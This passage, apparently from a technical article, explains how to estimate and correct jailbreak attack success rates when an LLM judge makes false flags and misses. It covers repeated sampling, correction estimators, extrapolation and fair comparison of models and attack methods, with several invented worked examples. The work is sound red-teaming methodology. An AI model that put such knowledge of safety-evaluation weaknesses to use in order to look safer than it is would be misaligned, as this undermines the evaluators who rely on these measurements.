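*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller has f = 0.1%, about half of its detections are false. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the miss rate, here a tenth, but the relative overstatement from false detections grows without limit as violations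 become rarer.

Pinterest does not always apply the correction, because doing so adds the uncertainty in f to the published figure. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. In the 100-request example, f is about 0.9% and the measured flag rate is 1.5%, a ratio of about 0.6, which is six times the one-tenth threshold.

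They also warn that error rates from a convenient validation set mislead if the labeller errs more on the posts that people see most, so they estimate s and f on a subsample of the same weighted sample that produces the main figure. Evaluators face a similar problem when runs stop at the first flag. Most of the responses then come from requests that rarely produce a flag, so an f averaged over all responses mainly reflects those requests.

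### The uncertainty in a corrected share

The corrected share inherits uncertainty from the flag rate and from both error rates. Lee and colleagues combine them in one interval. With n judged responses, m₀ labelled harmless responses and m₁ labelled harmful ones, the 95% margin on either side of b is

1.96 × √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f),

where q is the flag rate. To make the interval reliable with few labels, they adjust the inputs before using the formula:

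- They add two imaginary responses to each labelled group, one flagged and one not, so f becomes (false flags + 1)/(m₀ + 2), and likewise for s.
- They add 3.84 imaginary responses to the main run, half of them flagged.
- They recalculate b from these values and shift the centre of the interval by 7.68 × [b × s(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − b) × f(1 − f)/m₀], using the enlarged group sizes.
- They cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

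Suppose the judge flags 1,500 of 100,000 responses from the target model. On a separate set labelled by humans, it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless responses and 85 of 100 harmful ones. The corrected attack success rate is 0.60%, with an interval from 0 to about 1.3%. Even with 1,100 human labels, the evaluators cannot rule out that the target model produced no harmful responses. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate, f, so judging more responses would barely narrow the interval.

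The method's rule for dividing labels between the two groups, with f and s taken from a small pilot, is

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √( f / (1 − s) ).

For the figures above, the rule gives about 17 harmless responses per harmful one, while minimising the variance directly gives about 46. The two differ because the rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose flag rate would almost equal the true harm rate, but here the flag rate is two and a half times the harm rate. Using the rule anyway would widen the interval by only about 1%.

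Lee and colleagues also compare correcting the judge with having people label random responses directly. They find that when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance for the same number of labels if the true rate is between roughly 1% and 99%. When both are 95%, that range is 6% to 94%, and when both are below about 85%, there is no such range. In the example, estimating a true rate of 0.6% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 5,700 human labels on random responses without the judge, or more than 13,000 labelled harmless responses to correct the judge.

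They tested the interval by simulating a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The simulation covered true rates from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, so it tested nothing between zero and 5%. The interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every rate tested, whereas an interval around the raw flag rate almost never did. The intervals were also reliable on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, but none of seven judges was good enough to beat human labels alone.

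### Why this formula does not correct ASR@N

The reported ASR cannot replace the flag rate in the formula, because the judge's error rates describe single responses, while an ASR@1,000 describes requests that each had 1,000 chances to draw a flag. With s = 85% and f = 1%, an ASR@1,000 of 70% would become (70 − 1)/(85 − 1) = 82%, so the correction would raise the measured success rate even for a judge that mostly raises false flags. If false flags were independent, a judge with f = 1% would flag more than 99.9% of harmless requests at that N. It would flag broken requests almost equally often, so with per-request rates the denominator would be close to zero and the formula could not give a useful estimate.

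The formula does work if both error rates describe whole requests at the same N. In one condition of the study by Vega and colleagues, for example, the judge flagged at least one response in 19.7% of the groups of 25 harmless responses and missed none of the groups with real compliance. A reported ASR@25 of 40% would then become (40 − 19.7)/(100 − 19.7), or about 25%. But to measure these rates, people have to decide whether each group contains any harm, which is feasible for 25 responses but hardly for 1,000. The rates also change with N and with how rare harm is on the broken requests.

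Evaluators also cannot convert a corrected average harm rate into an ASR, because harmful responses, like flagged ones, can be distributed across requests in many ways. If 100 requests with 1,000 responses each yield 600 harmful responses in total, the ASR@1,000 is 1% if one request produced all of them and 100% if each request produced six.

Correcting each request separately is also unreliable, because the judge's errors are clustered in a few requests. With f = 0.9% for every request, the judge should raise about nine false flags per 1,000 harmless responses. The sixty requests with one or five flags all fall below that, so the formula would set their rate of harmful responses to zero and give an ASR of 10%. In the hand check above, 22 of those sixty requests had a confirmed harmful response. The average f is much too high for them because the ten heavily flagged requests account for most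 of the false flags.

### Using labels from the run itself

If people have labelled a random sample from the run, evaluators can estimate the share of harmful responses without treating s and f as fixed properties of the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the flag rate over the whole run and subtracts the judge's average excess over the human labels in the sample. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adds an adjustment:

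b = human rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in whole run − flag rate in sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with an estimator built from the efficient influence function, a tool from statistical theory that identifies the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach with large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, that estimator reduces to something simple:

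b = flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × harmful share of unflagged responses.

This equals the sum of the confirmed and missed harm. In the 100-request example, the estimates from the earlier audits were 600 correct flags and 370 misses, so b is 0.60% + 0.37% = 0.97%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimator has the widest intervals unless the judge is perfect. Plain PPI has the next widest, and PPI++ with the best λ, maximum likelihood and the influence-function estimator tie for the narrowest. The table uses their variance formulas for a case where harm is rare, with b = 0.6%, s = 85%, f = 1%, a very large run and 1,000 human labels. The last row uses the influence-function formula, but with the responses to label chosen differently.

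| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.76 points |
| PPI | ±0.64 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.48 points |
| PPI++ or influence function | ±0.40 points |
| Influence-function formula with 300 flagged and 700 unflagged responses | ±0.23 points |

The margins are rough, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about six harmful responses. Even so, choosing which responses to label matters more than choosing among the best estimators. The influence-function formula allows flagged responses to be oversampled because it requires random sampling only within the flagged and unflagged groups. Plain PPI would need weights to correct for the oversampling.

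A weak judge added little in the study's real data. For three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the researchers estimated how often people preferred one model, using 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 per pair). The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with the three best methods. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide. Two of the three pairs had at least one judge whose sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14, compared with 1 for guessing.

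### Error rates borrowed from another model

The Rogan–Gladen estimator has wide intervals, but Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when harm is more common in the labelled set than in the run, provided that s and f are the same in both. PPI and corrections based on precision become biased in that case, because precision changes with how common harm is. Evaluators could therefore measure s and f once, on a set with plenty of harmful responses, and reuse them for every target model.

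Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when the error rates differ. The correction divides any mismatch by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or s − f, so a judge with J = 0.2 magnifies the mismatch fivefold. In the case study, two judges decided whether answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark, were correct. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table gives the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

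| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected, and nothing in the interval indicated that the sign was wrong. PPI++ got the sign right but exaggerated the lead. J was below 0.2 for Gemma's answers under both judges and between 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's, so anyone who checked J for each model would have had a warning. In mathematics, that check would have raised no concern, because the 95% intervals for the difference in J between the models included zero. Shared rates still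 turned a true gap of 0.3 points in Gemma's favour into a confident deficit of 5.7 or 8.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A high J offers much less protection when harm is rare. A judge with s = 85% and f = 1% has J = 0.84, which looks excellent and magnifies errors by only a fifth. Suppose evaluators use the same f for a second target model. This model never does anything harmful, but it writes more half-answers, and the judge wrongly flags 1.4% of its responses. The corrected harm rate is then 0.48% instead of zero. If s is the same for both models, their J values differ by only 0.004, which no calibration study of practical size would detect. Evaluators of well-defended models need to compare f itself across models and check how large any difference is relative to the flag rate.

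A compromise is to use earlier knowledge to limit the error rates without fixing them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, s and f jointly by maximum likelihood, with s and f restricted to set bounds. In the paper's experiments, the bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. The bounds reduce variance but introduce some bias if they exclude the true rates. If s and f are instead fixed at incorrect values, the bias does not shrink as labels accumulate, so the unconstrained estimate eventually becomes more accurate.

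Their analysis also shows that a small error in the assumed s causes b/(1 − b) times as much bias as an equal error in f. At b = 0.6%, the error in f therefore causes about 166 times as much bias. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses with safety labels, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by around 9%. A version that estimated separate error rates for groups of responses with similar judge confidence lowered it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. That version allows for uneven judge error, but it still estimates a share of responses and so does not give an ASR@N.

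### Extrapolating from few samples to many

Judge error causes a further problem when evaluators sample a little and predict the rest. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER that predicts ASR@1,000 from 100 responses per request. It assumes that the chance of a flag varies across requests according to a beta distribution and estimates the distribution's two parameters, α and β, from the number of flags on each request. For large N, the share of requests without a flag then falls as a power of N. The version that usually worked best starts from the observed rate at a small number of responses, n:

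ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

A small α means that many requests have a near-zero chance of a flag, so the curve rises slowly. Across twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge, the average error at N = 1,000 was 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed flag rate directly gave an error of 12 points, because it treats a request with no flags in 100 responses as unbreakable.

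The study measured these errors against the judge's own verdicts on 10,000 responses per request, so SABER predicts the ASR measured by the judge, including the effect of the judge's mistakes. The study used two judges, the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions. For the same target model and attack method, the classifier's ASR@1,000 was higher in all six comparisons, by an average of 4 points, which is more than twice the average prediction error. For small random changes to the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 97.6% with the classifier and 88.0% with GPT-4.1-mini.

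False flags also change the shape of the curve. If the judge wrongly flags at least a share f of the responses to every request, every response has at least a chance f of being flagged. The power law depends on requests for which this chance is close to zero, so it no longer holds once N is well above 1/f. The share of unflagged requests then falls exponentially, faster than any power of N.

Suppose that 40 of 100 requests have p = 10%, the other 60 never produce harm, and the judge catches all harm. The table shows the results when evaluators fit a power law through the ASRs at 50 and 100 responses. This method is a simplified form of one of SABER's variants.

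| | Perfect judge | Judge with f = 0.1% on every request |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ASR@50 | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| Observed ASR@100 | 40.0% | 45.7% |
| Predicted ASR@1,000 | 41% | 55% |
| ASR@1,000 the judge would report | 40% | 78% |
| True ASR@1,000 | 40% | 40% |

At 100 responses, false flags add less than six points to the attack success rate, which evaluators might dismiss. The fit extrapolates from this error as if it were rare harm that longer sampling will uncover, so the prediction is 15 points above the true rate. The prediction is also 23 points below the rate the judge would report, so running the full evaluation would make it seem too low.

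Feng and colleagues note that their remaining errors are mostly underestimates, but they do not identify the cause. A minimum rate of false flags would produce that pattern, as would other departures from the beta distribution. The beta distribution failed a goodness-of-fit test in two of the twelve combinations and marginally failed in a third. They also describe an extension in which a share of requests is unbreakable, so that the ASR levels off below 100%. False flags undermine this extension because a request that the judge occasionally flags by mistake no longer looks unbreakable.

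Random misses distort an extrapolation less. If the judge's sensitivity is the same on every request, each request's probability of being flagged shrinks by the same factor, so the distribution of these probabilities keeps its shape near zero and α stays the same.

The practical remedy is to have people read the flagged responses, then fit the curve to the confirmed flags on each request. With 159 requests and 100 responses to each, a judge that flags 2% of responses produces about 320 flags to read. A forecast from unchecked flags is safe only if f multiplied by the *target* N is small, even if evaluators have judged few responses so far.

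### Choosing a correction

1. **Decide which rate needs correcting.** A share of harmful responses and an ASR@N need different methods, and a corrected value of one does not yield the other.

2. **For an ASR@N, begin with the number of flags on each request.** If people can read flags, they should start with the requests that have the fewest and stop on each request at the first correct flag. Evaluators can then report the confirmed ASR, with a range for any requests left open.

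3. **If people cannot check every request, measure precision separately for requests with few, several and many flags.** Within each group, multiplying by precision covers the case where a request's flags stand or fall together, and 1 − (1 − precision)^K covers independent errors. Evaluators should give both results. If all they have is a pooled precision, they should report the assumption-free range, even when it is as wide as 5% to 70%.

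4. **For a share of responses, use labels from the same run if possible.** People should label random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses, and evaluators should weight each group by its size.

5. **Use Rogan–Gladen when the error rates come from elsewhere.** It needs evidence that f is similar for the new target model, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in f. If the plausible values of f reach the flag rate, the data support only an upper limit on harm.

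6. **Correct before extrapolating.** A curve fitted to raw flags carries the judge's false-positive rate into the forecast, and subtracting a constant afterwards cannot remove it because its effect grows with N.

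## Comparing and reporting attack success rates

Researchers mostly use ASRs to compare a new model with an old one, or one attack method with another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such claims to a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, even if the difference is statistically significant. They argue that comparing two ASRs is sound if the true rates behind them answer the same question and each ASR measures its own true rate accurately.

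The first condition fails when the values of N differ, and the second fails when a judge's errors differ between the two models. Using two different judges can make either condition fail, because the judges may disagree about what counts as harm or make different mistakes.

### One judge with different errors on each model

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with one response per request. Two models each respond harmfully to half of the requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for model A and 60% for model B. Those figures imply that the judge misses 24% of model A's harmful responses and labels 16% of its harmless ones as harmful, compared with 10% and 30% for model B.

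| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (s) | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 84% = 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |

The judge makes more misses than false flags on model A, and more false flags than misses on model B. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it doesn't show this difference. The judge's errors can also reverse a ranking. If model B's true rate were only 30%, its expected ASR would be 48%, and it would still look less safe than model A despite being safer.

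Comparing s − f between models, as Fiedler recommends, would not reveal the problem either, since s − f is 60% for both. Correcting each ASR with that model's own error rates gives the right answer, 50% for both models. Correcting both with the average of the two models' error rates gives 38% and 62%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Real judges make this kind of error. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured the effect of such errors on a comparison outside safety testing. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic judge labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. The study compared how often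 the models made such claims after different follow-up prompts.

In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. It made only 18 false flags in all, so chance could explain much of that spread. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. By the judge's labels, one prompt produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the gap was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other gaps had the same direction under both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the gap depends on which model labels the responses, but not which labels are right.

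Repeated sampling makes small differences in f far more damaging. Suppose that p = 10% for 20 of 100 requests on model A and for 10 of them on model B, and that the other requests never produce harm. Suppose also that the judge flags every harmful response, but wrongly flags 0.01% of model A's harmless responses and 0.1% of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR@1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
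| Observed ASR@1 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| True ASR@1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Observed ASR@1,000 | 28% | 67% |

The judge ranks the models correctly with one response per request, but with 1,000 it makes the safer model look more than twice as easy to break. An audit of 1,000 random harmless responses from each model would be unlikely to reveal this error, because it would probably find no false flags for model A and about one for model B.

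### Different judges

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judge changes a comparison of attacks. They ran eight attack methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests each time. They scored the results with the same three judges as in the study's repeated-sampling experiment, described earlier: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B. The table gives the ASRs of three of the methods over the 150 request-model pairs, and the average for all eight.

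| Attack method | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Method 2 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Method 3 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Method 1 ranked first with two of the judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to method 1 and found that 31 only restated the request. A search for refusal phrases counts such responses as successes. No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier found no successes for method 2, while Qwen3-30B found 56.

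Part of these gaps may come from differences in the judges' decision rules. Some methods produced several responses per request. The phrase search counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, and the Qwen3-30B result used the highest score among them, but the classifier judged only the response that a separate scoring model had picked. The study had no independent human labels to show which judge was right. In the experiment with 100 responses per unchanged request, one author estimated the ASR at about 42% from an informal reading, closest to Qwen3-30B's 50%.

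The order of the three target models was more stable. Averaged over the attack methods, Vicuna was the least safe and Llama 2 the safest with every judge. The size of the difference varied by judge, with Vicuna's ASR about twice Llama 2's under the phrase search and nearly five times Llama 2's under Qwen3-30B. The order of models can also change with the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

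Two judges can report similar ASRs while disagreeing about individual responses, because false flags and misses can cancel out. Of the 330 non-refusals in Mu's comparison, people counted 22% as successes and the JailbreakBench judge flagged 26%, but the judge made 30 false flags and missed 18 successes. Under repeated sampling, the two totals would probably diverge, because false flags add up and random misses matter less.

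### Different numbers of samples

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published claim that one attack method was better than another because it had an ASR of 89% against 31%. The 31% came from one response per request, while the 89% came from picking the best of 392. Because the numbers of attempts were so unequal, the gap is weak evidence about which method is more effective per attempt.

They also tried the simplest alternative, repeating the original request. Sampling fifty highly random responses per request gave an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of an attack's reported success can come from the number of attempts.

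Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing the number of responses allowed per request. On Vicuna, the first method scored 32% with one response per request, and the second scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. This change also cut the second method's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses doesn't explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the runs and make no claim of statistical significance.

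If evaluators publish the number of flags on each request, anyone can recalculate the ASR for a smaller number of responses, n. For a request with K flags among N responses, the chance that n of them drawn at random include at least one flag is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the evaluation of 100 requests, the average over all requests gives an ASR@50 of about 17%, compared with an ASR@1,000 of 70% from the same verdicts. The calculation only works for smaller N, and only if sampling did not stop at the first flag.

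### How to make a fair comparison

Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating what counts as success, matching the number of responses, checking the judge against independent labels, and showing how success grows with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues add that evaluators should report the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack method.

A comparison of two models should start with the same requests, N and generation settings for both. These settings include the maximum response length, which matters because measured ASRs have fallen when target models wrote longer responses, possibly because judge errors vary with length. A comparison of attack methods also needs a baseline that repeats the unchanged request N times. The requests should also be checked to see whether compliance would break the developer's policy. In one published set of ten requests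 about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where it clearly would.

Evaluators should settle on the judge, its instructions, the threshold and the decision rule before they see any results. If an attack method selects its outputs with the same judge that later scores them, it will favour outputs that the judge wrongly flags, so a different judge should do the final scoring.

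Each model and each attack method then needs its own audit, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy depends on the combination of the two. Random audits need many responses to compare false-positive rates. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference when f is around 20% to 30% takes 292 harmless responses per condition. By a similar calculation, telling f = 0.1% from f = 0.2% would take about 23,500 per model. It takes less work to check the deciding flags on each request, as in the earlier hand check, using the same procedure for both models.

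Because both models receive the same requests, evaluators can compare them request by request. Suppose people confirm successes on 30 of 100 requests for model A and 20 for model B. Both models fail on 15 requests, only A fails on another 15, and only B fails on five. The gap is 10 points, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √[15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² / 100] / 100 = 8.5 points.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points, so model B appears safer. If we treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the margin would be 12 points and the interval would include zero.

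That interval still assumes that every confirmed result is final. If the audit left two requests unresolved for model A and four for model B, the gap on these 100 requests could be anywhere from 6 to 12 points, and adding the sampling error would widen the interval to about −4 to 21. The data would then no longer show which model is safer, and the evaluators should either resolve the open requests or report that the comparison is inconclusive.

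When a correction relies on estimated error rates, the interval must also account for the uncertainty in those rates. Fiedler does this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times on randomly redrawn data. Each round redraws the human-labelled responses and, separately, the test requests, keeping both models' results on a request together. The spread of the recalculated gaps between the models gives the interval. Fiedler also recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. If the judge performs poorly or unevenly, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

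### A reporting template

The template below uses the invented evaluation of 100 requests and the audits from earlier sections. The judge's settings are also invented, as is the detail that all 17 missed responses came from requests with a correct flag.

| Item | Entry | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and N | 100 requests, 1,000 responses each | Readers cannot compare the ASR with any other. |
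| Stopping rule | None; the judge scored all 100,000 responses | Runs may have ended on false flags, which would make a corrected ASR too low. |
| Decision rule | One flag breaks a request | The same verdicts could give 70%, 30% or 10%. |
| Judge | Exact model version, full scoring instructions, temperature 0 | Readers cannot apply error rates from other studies or tell whether a rerun would give the same verdicts. |
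| Threshold | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The successes may include many half-answers. |
| Flags per request | None on 30 requests, 1 on 40, 5 on 20, 136 on 10 | Readers cannot calculate the ASR at smaller N or see how many successes depend on one verdict. |
| Audit of flagged responses | 300 random flags: 40% upheld, f about 0.9%. About 150 labels chosen by request: a correct flag on 30 requests, 2 requests unresolved | The raw ASR is only an upper limit on the share of requests with a correct flag. |
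| Audit of unflagged responses | 300 labels, weighted by group: 17 harmful, about 370 misses in the run, s about 62% | A low ASR may mean that the judge cannot recognise the harm. |
| Raw rates | ASR@1 1.5%, ASR@1,000 70% | Readers cannot see how much the correction changed. |
| Corrected rates | Harmful responses 0.97%. ASR@1,000 30% to 32%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 42% that excludes harm missed on other requests | Readers know how often the judge flagged something, and not how often the model did harm. |

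A reader who has only a raw ASR and N can still calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be to produce the whole figure from a perfectly safe model:

f = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/N).

False flags alone would produce an ASR of 70% if the judge's false positive rate f were 0.12% at N = 1,000, 2.4% at N = 50 or 70% at N = 1. These values assume that false flags are spread evenly across requests. If they cluster on some requests, the average f would have to be higher to produce the same ASR. Few published audits can rule out an f of 0.12%, so an unaudited ASR@1,000 of 70% could come from a model that never did anything harmful. An unaudited ASR@1 of 70% almost certainly reflects some real harm, unless the judge is as crude as a search for refusal phrases.

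Evaluators should also keep a complete log, because without one they can rarely fix a flawed comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and any judge output that the software could not parse. If the responses are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can release a table with the request number, the judge's score and any human label for each response, which lets others recalculate the ASR at a smaller N, with another threshold or under a different decision rule.
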